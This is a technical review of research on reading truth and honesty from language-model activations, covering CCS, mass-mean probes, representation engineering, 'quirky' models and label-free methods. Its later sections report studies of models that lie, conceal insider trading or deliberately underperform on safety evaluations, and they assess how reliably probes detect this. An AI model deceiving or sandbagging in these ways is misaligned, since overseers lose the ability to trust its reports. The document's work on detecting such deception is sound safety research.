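A two-dimensional example shows how far apart the two directions can be. Let θ = (2, 0), so truth affects only the first coordinate, and let Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], so the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to truth. The inverse of Σ is [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]] divided by 0.36, so Σ⁻¹θ is proportional to (1, −0.8), which is 38.7 degrees away from θ.

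The tilted direction is the better classifier because it uses the second axis to cancel noise on the first. The projected group averages are 2 apart along either (1, 0) or (1, −0.8), but the standard deviation is 1 for the first direction and 0.6 for the tilted one. If the groups are Gaussian and equal in size, this raises accuracy from 84% to 95%. The tilted direction is worse for changing an activation. The smallest shift along it that makes the probe score the average false statement like the average true one is (1.22, −0.98). This shift covers 61% of the distance between the groups on the axis that carries truth, and it also moves the activation along the second axis, which doesn't carry truth.

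Marks and Tegmark tested this on real models by shifting the end-of-statement activations while the model labelled Spanish statements "TRUE" or "FALSE". They measured how much the shift changed the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". Suppose this difference averages −0.6 for false statements and 0.4 for true ones, a gap of 1.0. If the shift raises the average for false statements to 0.2, it closes 0.8 of that gap, so the effect is 0.8. An effect of 1 means that the shift makes the model label false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones.

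| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Larger and smaller than | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
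| Larger and smaller than | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Larger and smaller than | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Among probes trained on true and false statements, the mass-mean direction had the largest effect in 14 of the 16 comparisons, although the methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Its advantage was large on the 13B model and modest on the 70B model, where almost all of the directions turned true into false. Zou and colleagues found a similar pattern for the happiness of a described scenario, where logistic regression was the most accurate classifier but hardly changed what the model wrote, and the mean difference did best overall.

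The last row of the table casts some doubt on the claim that these interventions act on truth. In the 70B model, a direction learned from likely and unlikely text was slightly better at making the model treat false statements as true than the direction learned from number comparisons. The test used only affirmative Spanish statements, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95, so a shift toward "probable" could easily look like a shift toward "true". Running the same experiment on negated statements would have been more informative. Marks and Tegmark list the strength of the likely-text control among the questions they couldn't answer.

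### How CCS fared on these statements

Marks and Tegmark fitted CCS to pairs made from a city statement and its negation, or from a "larger than" statement and its "smaller than" counterpart. Levinstein and Herrmann had previously found near-chance accuracy with pairs of the first kind. On the 13B and 70B models tested here, CCS transferred about as well as the methods trained on labels. The models, layers and statements all differ from the earlier test, so it's hard to know which change explains the better result. When the directions were used to intervene on the models, CCS had roughly the same effect as logistic regression. The CCS effects are less certain than they appear in the table, because the first version of the paper reported 0.49 and 0.84 for the same 13B model and city data, while the later version reports 0.31 and 0.73. The mass-mean figures barely changed between versions.

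The introduction to *The Geometry of Truth* describes CCS less favorably than these results would suggest. It cites the method as a sign that models may have a truth direction, but says it has "similar generalization issues" to Azaria and Mitchell's probe. The first version also criticizes the "complicated and inconsistently structured prompts" of the 2022 experiments.

Of the four claims from 2022, Marks and Tegmark keep the one about looking in the activations. They extend the claim about a shared direction to negated statements and add causal tests, but limit it to sufficiently large models. Hidden knowledge motivates their work, though they don't test whether a model outputs something it represents as false. They drop the claim about finding truth without labels, since their method needs labels to compute the two averages. They borrowed most visibly from Li's group, which gave them the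 name and idea of the mass-mean direction, and from Levinstein and Herrmann, whom they followed in using negation.

### Reading a concept from random pairs

*Representation Engineering* came from a large team led by the Center for AI Safety. Its reading method, linear artificial tomography (LAT), places each example in a template about the concept. For truthfulness, the template presents a question and an answer and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". The researchers run 5 to 128 such texts through the model and record the activation at the last token, just before the model would output its judgment. They pair the texts at random, subtract one activation from the other in each pair, scale the differences, and take their top principal component as the "reading vector". Projecting a new activation onto this vector gives its truthfulness score.

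This closely resembles the principal-component variant that Burns and colleagues published in 2022, but random pairs have a different effect from contrast pairs. The questions in a random pair differ as well as the answers, and often both answers are true or both are false. In the variance formula from Emmons's commentary, the term that rewards opposite signs, −2E[XY], becomes zero because the two texts are unrelated. Apart from the scaling, LAT with random pairs therefore finds the direction along which the activations vary most. It keeps something like the confidence condition of CCS but not the consistency condition.

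The template has to compensate for this by making truthfulness the main thing that varies. Zou and colleagues found that removing the template greatly reduced accuracy in reading the happiness of scenarios. They also report that a small fraction of runs fail because the top component picks up a superficial feature of the sample, and that pairs that differ only in the target concept can work better.

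They describe the procedure as unsupervised, but they use labels to decide which end of the vector means "true" and which layer to read. For one set of texts, they used 25 labelled examples for this. In the 2022 experiments, CCS also needed an outside decision about which end meant "true", but not about which layer to read.

The paper compares LAT with CCS on DeBERTa, using six of the ten datasets from 2022.

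| Dataset | CCS | LAT |
|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 61% | 90% |
| RTE (inference) | 82% | 90% |
| BoolQ (yes-no questions) | 67% | 77% |
| QNLI (inference) | 68% | 70% |
| PIQA (physical reasoning) | 52% | 70% |
| Story Cloze (story endings) | 86% | 97% |
| Mean | 69% | 82% |

Zou and colleagues took the CCS scores from the 2022 paper instead of rerunning the method. For LAT, they used new templates and read the token that names the concept, such as "plausible", whereas CCS used other prompts and the last token. The 13-point gap could therefore come as much from the prompts and the choice of token as from the way of finding the direction. Omitting the sentiment and topic datasets also lowers the CCS average on this model by about nine points. The most informative baseline would have been the 2022 principal-component variant with the LAT templates, but the comparison doesn't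 include it.

### Truthfulness and honesty

Zou and colleagues call a model truthful if it avoids asserting what is false, and honest if it asserts what it believes. A model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and gives that answer, is honest but not truthful. A false answer can therefore come from a lack of knowledge or from dishonesty, and checking the answer against the facts doesn't show which.

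They tried to separate the two causes with TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions that Li's group used. In its hardest multiple-choice form, standard scoring picks the answer with the highest probability under the model. As another baseline, they asked the model to rate in words how truthful each answer was. They ran LAT with three different sets of example texts, none taken from TruthfulQA's test questions.

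| LLaMA-2-Chat model | Standard scoring | Rating in words | LAT, range over three sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13B | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70B | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

Zou and colleagues conclude from the gap between standard scoring and LAT that most of the low scores reflect dishonesty. The middle column makes this hard to accept for the larger models. The 70B model's accuracy nearly doubles when it is asked how truthful each answer is, so much of the information LAT reads is also available in the model's output. Standard scoring measures which answer is the more probable text, which favors common misconceptions. The 7B model gives better evidence of information missing from the output, because asking it to rate the answers barely helped, while LAT raised its accuracy by at least 24 points.

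In a test with misleading prompts, robustness depended on where the researchers read the activations, as in the 2022 test on UnifiedQA. When the user suggested an answer, the accuracy of LAT at the last token fell by 30% of its original value on the 7B model and 24% on the 13B model. At the middle token of the word "truthfulness", it fell by about 1% or less. Accuracy based on ratings in words fell by 15% on the 7B model and 21% on the 13B model.

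### Detecting lies and steering toward honesty

To find a vector for honesty, Zou and colleagues took true statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset and told the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making them. Each statement is the same in both versions, so the vector can't depend on whether the statement is true. On held-out examples, they could use the vector to tell which instruction the model had received with over 90% accuracy.

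They built a lie detector by adding up the scores across the middle 20 layers at every token. In one demonstration, the model answers as a student with a D- who has thrown away the teacher's gradebook, and the teacher asks everyone to report their own grade. The detector responded strongly when the model reported a B+. It also responded when the model truthfully reported the D-, which the researchers link to the 37% probability that the model assigned to "C" at that point. It also responded to phrases that only discussed lying.

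This is a step toward the stress test that Burns and colleagues had proposed, but it consists of selected examples with no false-alarm rate, and Zou and colleagues leave a full evaluation to later research. In *The Road To Honest AI*, an essay for general readers on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander inferred from the falling honesty score that models are lying when they hallucinate. The score also reacts to talk about lying, so it is not specific enough to support that inference. Alexander asks whether adding a "power-seeking" vector makes a model seek power or only mention it, and the same doubt applies to honesty.

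The researchers then compared three ways to control a model:

- Add the reading vector to the activations, with the same vector for every input.
- Run each input with two opposed prompts, "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", and add the difference between the activations. This "contrast vector" depends on the input and requires over three times the computation.
- Train small additional weight matrices to produce a similar change, a method they call low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA). It adds almost no cost when the model runs.

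| TruthfulQA, standard scoring | No control | ActAdd | Reading vector | Contrast vector | LoRRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0% | 33.7% | 34.1% | 47.9% | 42.3% |
| 13B | 35.9% | 38.8% | 42.4% | 54.0% | 47.5% |

ActAdd is a variant of an earlier steering method by Turner and colleagues. Prompting the models to be more truthful did not raise their scores. The paper's main result is the contrast vector's gain of 18.1 points on the 13B model, which the researchers call state of the art for the time. The fixed reading vector, the closest of the three to a truth direction in the 2022 sense, added only 3.1 and 6.5 points. Li's group had also found that a fixed shift did little for multiple-choice accuracy. The largest gains came from a change that the researchers recomputed for each input, so they are weaker evidence that one direction governs honesty everywhere.

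Zou and colleagues describe the 2022 work as finding truthfulness "by enforcing logical consistency properties", and they credit it with showing that models often contain knowledge of an answer they don't output. They strengthen this into a claim about dishonesty. They also study activations, but they look for directions for morality, emotion, power and other concepts as well as truth, and they give honesty a separate vector. Like the 2022 work, they aim to do without labels, partly because human labels could bias a search for knowledge that people lack. The 2022 work thought this was possible because truth obeys rules of logic, whereas Zou and colleagues rely on a well-chosen prompt to make the concept stand out. Their reading method resembles the 2022 principal-component variant, but they don't present it as a version of that variant, and the resemblance alone doesn't show that one came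 from the other.

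## December 2023 to 2026: testing whether the directions track truth

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy the CCS loss, which is low when a probe gives confident, opposite answers to the two halves of a contrast pair. In December 2023, Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-no feature of a question can satisfy this loss. Later work tested whether models have a single truth direction and whether a probe can detect when a model is being deceptive.

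### Why consistency does not single out knowledge

The proof is short. Let h be any property of a question that is either 1 or 0, such as whether the question contains the letter "z". Define a probe by p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. Both parts of the loss are then zero for every question:

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The averaged answer, ½[h + 1 − (1 − h)], equals h. A probe with a perfect CCS score can therefore detect only whether a "z" is present. A second theorem covers a slightly corrected version of the loss. It shows that for any probe and any chosen set of answers, one can construct another probe that gives those answers and has the same loss as the first.

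The theorems concern only what the loss permits. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't show that a linear probe can compute such a feature from a real model's activations, or that training would find it. A linear probe can do this only if the activations contain a combination of the feature and the answer word that flips between "Yes" and "No". Experiments are needed to determine whether models compute such combinations.

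In one experiment, the researchers gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews in prompts that mentioned a fictional expert named Alice. They wrote that everyone copies Alice's answers, gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review, positive or negative, and ended the prompt with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". Without Alice in the prompt, the label-free methods classified the reviews well. With her in it, CCS, the principal-component variant and a clustering method all predicted her opinion but not the review's sentiment.

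This prompt encourages the model to agree with Alice. Farquhar and colleagues also note that the probes may only have detected whether the two sentiment words in the prompt matched. A subtler experiment avoids the second problem. The task was to name the topic of a text, and in the worked examples Alice answered correctly except about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. The probes differed only in their random starting points. The other label-free methods mostly still gave the right answer.

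Burns had suggested that a model might contain few enough truth-like features that researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because tracking the beliefs of different cultures, political groups and famous people helps a model predict internet text. Adding more rules of logic to the loss wouldn't isolate the model's own knowledge, since a group's or person's beliefs can be just as consistent. This objection applies to any search based on consistency, not just to the one loss function the theorems cover.

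### Models trained to err on cue

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether the right answer stays readable when a model gives a wrong one. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, the mistake is accepting a sum whose first digit is one too high, so with "Bob" in the prompt the model should call "31 + 44 = 85" true.

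The hardest test imitates a supervisor who can check only easy, honest answers. The researchers fitted probes on the easiest quarter of the "Alice" questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of the "Bob" questions. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true item above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. They then converted it into the share of a gap:

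share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor, 0.53 on average, is the score of a probe trained to reproduce the mistaken answers. The ceiling, 0.87, is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in the honest setting.

| Probe | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% |
| Mean difference on contrast pairs | 72% |
| Mean difference on single prompts | 69% |
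| Logistic regression on single prompts | 68% |
| CCS, fitted on easy "Alice" questions | 54% |
| Principal component, fitted on easy "Alice" questions | 54% |
| Principal component, fitted on all questions | 36% |
| CCS, fitted on all questions | 15% |

When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89% of the gap. These results support Burns's aim by showing that a linear probe can often recover the right answer from a model that outputs a wrong one. But they count against his method. CCS did much worse when it used the unlabelled questions that only a label-free method can use, even though the researchers used correct answers to decide which end of the direction meant "true".

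CCS had one advantage over supervised probes from late layers, which sometimes switched to predicting the model's mistaken output. CCS and the principal-component variant rarely did. Mallen and colleagues suggest designing a supervised method that also tends to avoid this switch. Recovering the correct answer may be easier in their setup than in practice, because the same training that taught each model to err under "Bob" taught it to answer correctly under "Alice".

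### A truth direction that flips under negation

The experiments so far don't explain why probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, as Levinstein and Herrmann had found. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, attribute the failure to a second direction. A general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for all statements. A polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, does the same for affirmative statements but is reversed for negated ones. They approximate each activation as

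a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the dataset, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The activations of true and false statements therefore differ by 2(t_G + t_P) when the statements are affirmative and by 2(t_G − t_P) when they are negated.

A mean-difference probe trained on affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P. How well it separates negated statements depends on

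(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G and t_P have equal length, the probe gives true and false negations the same average score. If t_P is twice as long as t_G, the probe tends to score true negations below false ones. Training on both affirmative and negated statements lets the contributions of t_P cancel out.

The product τ·p indicates whether the sentence would be true without the word "not", so t_P behaves like the association feature that Marks and Tegmark had proposed. Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from labelled affirmative and negated statements on six topics. In layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, t_G separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. Projections onto t_P gave an AUROC near 1 for affirmative statements and near 0 for negated ones. The researchers found a similar pair of directions in Gemma and Mistral models, and t_G also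 worked on German sentences and on statements joined by "and" or "or".

### Counting the directions in a contrast

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found a way to count such directions without labels. They first removed each part of the CCS loss in turn. On five datasets where CCS works well, accuracy was 60% to 70% without the confidence loss and 81% to 100% without the consistency loss. The confidence loss steers the probe away from directions along which the activations hardly vary.

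Their alternative uses part of the variance formula from Emmons's commentary, E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY], where X and Y are the projections of a pair's two activations. The principal-component variant maximises the whole sum, so it can choose a direction just because the activations vary a lot along it. Schouten and Bloem keep only the last term, −2E[XY]. The directions that maximise it are the eigenvectors of a matrix, which can be calculated exactly without a random starting point. Each one's eigenvalue measures how strongly the two halves of the pairs oppose each other along it. If the contrast isolates a single feature, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest.

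When both methods used Llama-2-7B's activation at the final full stop, the new method scored 93% to 99% on three datasets and the principal-component variant scored 51% to 56%. Consistency can therefore matter more than Emmons's comparison suggested, at least when truth isn't the main source of variation.

The eigenvalues also help explain why CCS does badly on COPA, the dataset about plausible causes and effects. Two eigenvalues stand out. The direction for the first predicts the right answer only 53% of the time, and the examples with the largest projections show that it separates pleasant from unpleasant outcomes, such as "I smiled at him" and "I confronted him" as possible effects of "A man cut in front of me in the long line". The direction for the second predicts the right answer 70% of the time. The model's activations therefore contained information about the right answer, but the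 contrast pairs differed in sentiment as well as truth.

The eigenvalues make the problem that Farquhar and colleagues identified easier to diagnose, but don't solve it. They showed that COPA's contrast involves more than one feature, but the researchers had to read examples and check answers to learn what each direction represented.

On statements about cities, the method found three directions, one for whether the statement is true, one for whether it would be true without "not", and one for whether it contains "not". The first two correspond to those of Bürger and colleagues. The third doesn't appear in their account because they subtract a separate average from the negated datasets.

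### Layers, harder tasks and wording

In April 2026, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi showed in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the balance between the two truth directions changes with depth. They trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onward, probes trained on plain statements about cities were nearly perfect on similar statements. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way also worked on negated statements.

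The equation above predicts this pattern. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounts for about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues chose for a closely related model, each accounts for about 33%. By the middle layers, the general direction dominates. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern reflects a transition in the model's processing. Their result doesn't fully explain the failures Levinstein and Herrmann reported, which occurred in the late layers of an older model.

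The probes did worse when a statement required more than recalling facts. One task was to judge whether exactly two of five listed cities were in a given country. A probe trained on this task reached an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on a two-city version reached only 0.57. In arithmetic, probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalled facts.

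These failures may have different causes. In the five-city task, the activations contained usable information that the two-city probe missed, which counts against a shared direction. In the harder arithmetic, the model may not have worked out the answer by the end of the equation, and the study didn't check the model's own answers. The study's harder statements are also longer, so length may have contributed.

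Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact also changed the best probe direction, making it almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. But asking for a judgment helped probes transfer between some tasks, and those trained on two-operation equations then averaged 0.96 on the simple factual tasks. A probe applied to a statement without a question may therefore miss information that the model computes only when asked.

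Wording could also explain some of the earlier successes. In *How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026), the independent researcher Pranjal Garg measured how well the text alone predicts the labels in several well-known probing studies. Garg trained classifiers on short sequences of letters and words from Marks and Tegmark's statements, without using a language model. These classifiers were near chance within most datasets but reached 97% to 99% on the "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, so a probe trained and tested on the same comparisons shows little about a model's knowledge.

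The transfer results hold up much better under Garg's check, which makes it unlikely that simple wording explains them. Text classifiers trained on the number comparisons scored 49% on the Spanish translations, where the published probes scored 97%. Classifiers trained on cities and their negations scored 50% on negated translations, where the probes scored 96% to 99%.

### Catching a model that deceives

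Burns and colleagues had proposed lie detection as a stress test for their approach, which a truth probe could pass by showing that a model represents its own statement as false. Bürger and colleagues built a detector from their two directions and trained it only on simple factual statements. It was 94% accurate at detecting lies that models generated in realistic scenarios. Azaria and Mitchell's probe had done much worse on a model's own sentences, but the false ones were ordinary errors. A model may represent such an error as true, in which case a truth probe could not detect it.

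An accuracy of 94% may still be too low for monitoring. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 94% of lies and 94% of honest answers, and one answer in 1,000 is a lie. Out of 100,000 answers, it would catch 94 of the 100 lies but also flag 5,994 honest answers.

Mallen and colleagues tried to detect untruthful behavior without any examples of it. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on easy questions in the honest setting, then measured how far new outputs departed from that pattern. The best versions distinguished hard "Bob" questions from hard "Alice" questions with an average AUROC of 0.95. But on questions about capitals, where the model behaved similarly under both names, the AUROC was still 0.69 to 0.90. Some of the signal may therefore come from the name in the prompt rather than the false answer.

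In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained several probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to detect deception itself. They tested the probes on cases where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations, which is close to the stress test that Burns's group wanted. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) report in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* that logistic regression was the best of these probes at separating deceptive responses from unrelated transcripts.

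Bajwa and Poesio used the same kind of training data on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took 306 true statements from Azaria and Mitchell, cut the last five words of each so that the ending could make it true or false, and told the model to be either honest or deceptive. The probe reads only the shortened statement, which is the same under both instructions, so it can't use the statement's truth and has to detect how the instruction affects the model's processing. This makes it closer to Zou and colleagues' honesty vector than to a truth direction.

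One of Bajwa and Poesio's test sets contains 54 examples in which honest and deceptive answers have the same wording, and only the background information makes an answer deceptive. The other has 742 role-playing examples in which the answers differ, so a probe might succeed by detecting falsehood rather than deception. They found that logistic regression detected deception better, while the mean-difference direction steered the model better, as in the earlier experiments on truth. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false claims, and they attribute part of the reversal to the data. They measured detection by AUROC, which shows how well a probe ranks deceptive examples above honest ones but doesn't give the false-alarm rate at any cut-off.

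### Label-free comparisons after CCS

Some recent methods still use pairs of texts without labels, but don't expect consistency alone to identify truth. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, fitted CCS to pairs of harmful and safe statements in 16 models. They append "Yes" and "No" to each statement and check whether the four resulting scores fit together. Their contradiction index is

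p(safe, yes)·p(harmful, yes) + p(safe, no)·p(harmful, no)

If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No" for both statements, the index is 0.82, a strong contradiction. If it reverses the scores for the harmful statement, the index falls to 0.18.

As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This worsened the scores of models that had separated harmful from safe statements, which suggests that their probes responded to the meaning of the negation. Extending CCS to harmfulness is useful for studying that feature, but it does little to support the claim that consistency identifies truth, because a statement can be harmful without being false.

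Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, use unlabelled pairs to find what a truth probe should ignore. They give a model the same question and proposed answer under different instructions, such as "Answer Yes or No" and "Answer A for correct or B for incorrect". Since the content stays the same, differences between the activations should reflect how the model has to express its judgment. The researchers find the main directions of these differences, typically about eight, and remove them from a probe direction w:

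w′ = (I − EEᵀ)w

The columns of E are the directions to remove, and I is the identity matrix. The calculation leaves only the part of w at right angles to all of those directions. For each task, the table shows AUROC under instructions that the researchers didn't use to find E for that task.

| Task and changed instruction | Original probe | After removal | Probe trained on the changed instruction |
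|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, "No" means correct | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 |
| Correctness, negated question | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| Entailment, negated question | 0.504 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Safety, negated question | 0.480 | 0.891 | 0.881 |

The original probe direction still comes from labelled examples, so this only partly revives the idea of finding truth without labels. A method that used labels from two answer formats did about as well, so the gain is in needing fewer labels. Jang and colleagues also fitted a probe to the model's own ordinary answers instead of correct labels. After the removal, the probe recovered those judgments even when the model's answers to the negated question contradicted them. That version needs no human labels, but it relies on the model's ordinary answers, which Burns wanted to avoid trusting.
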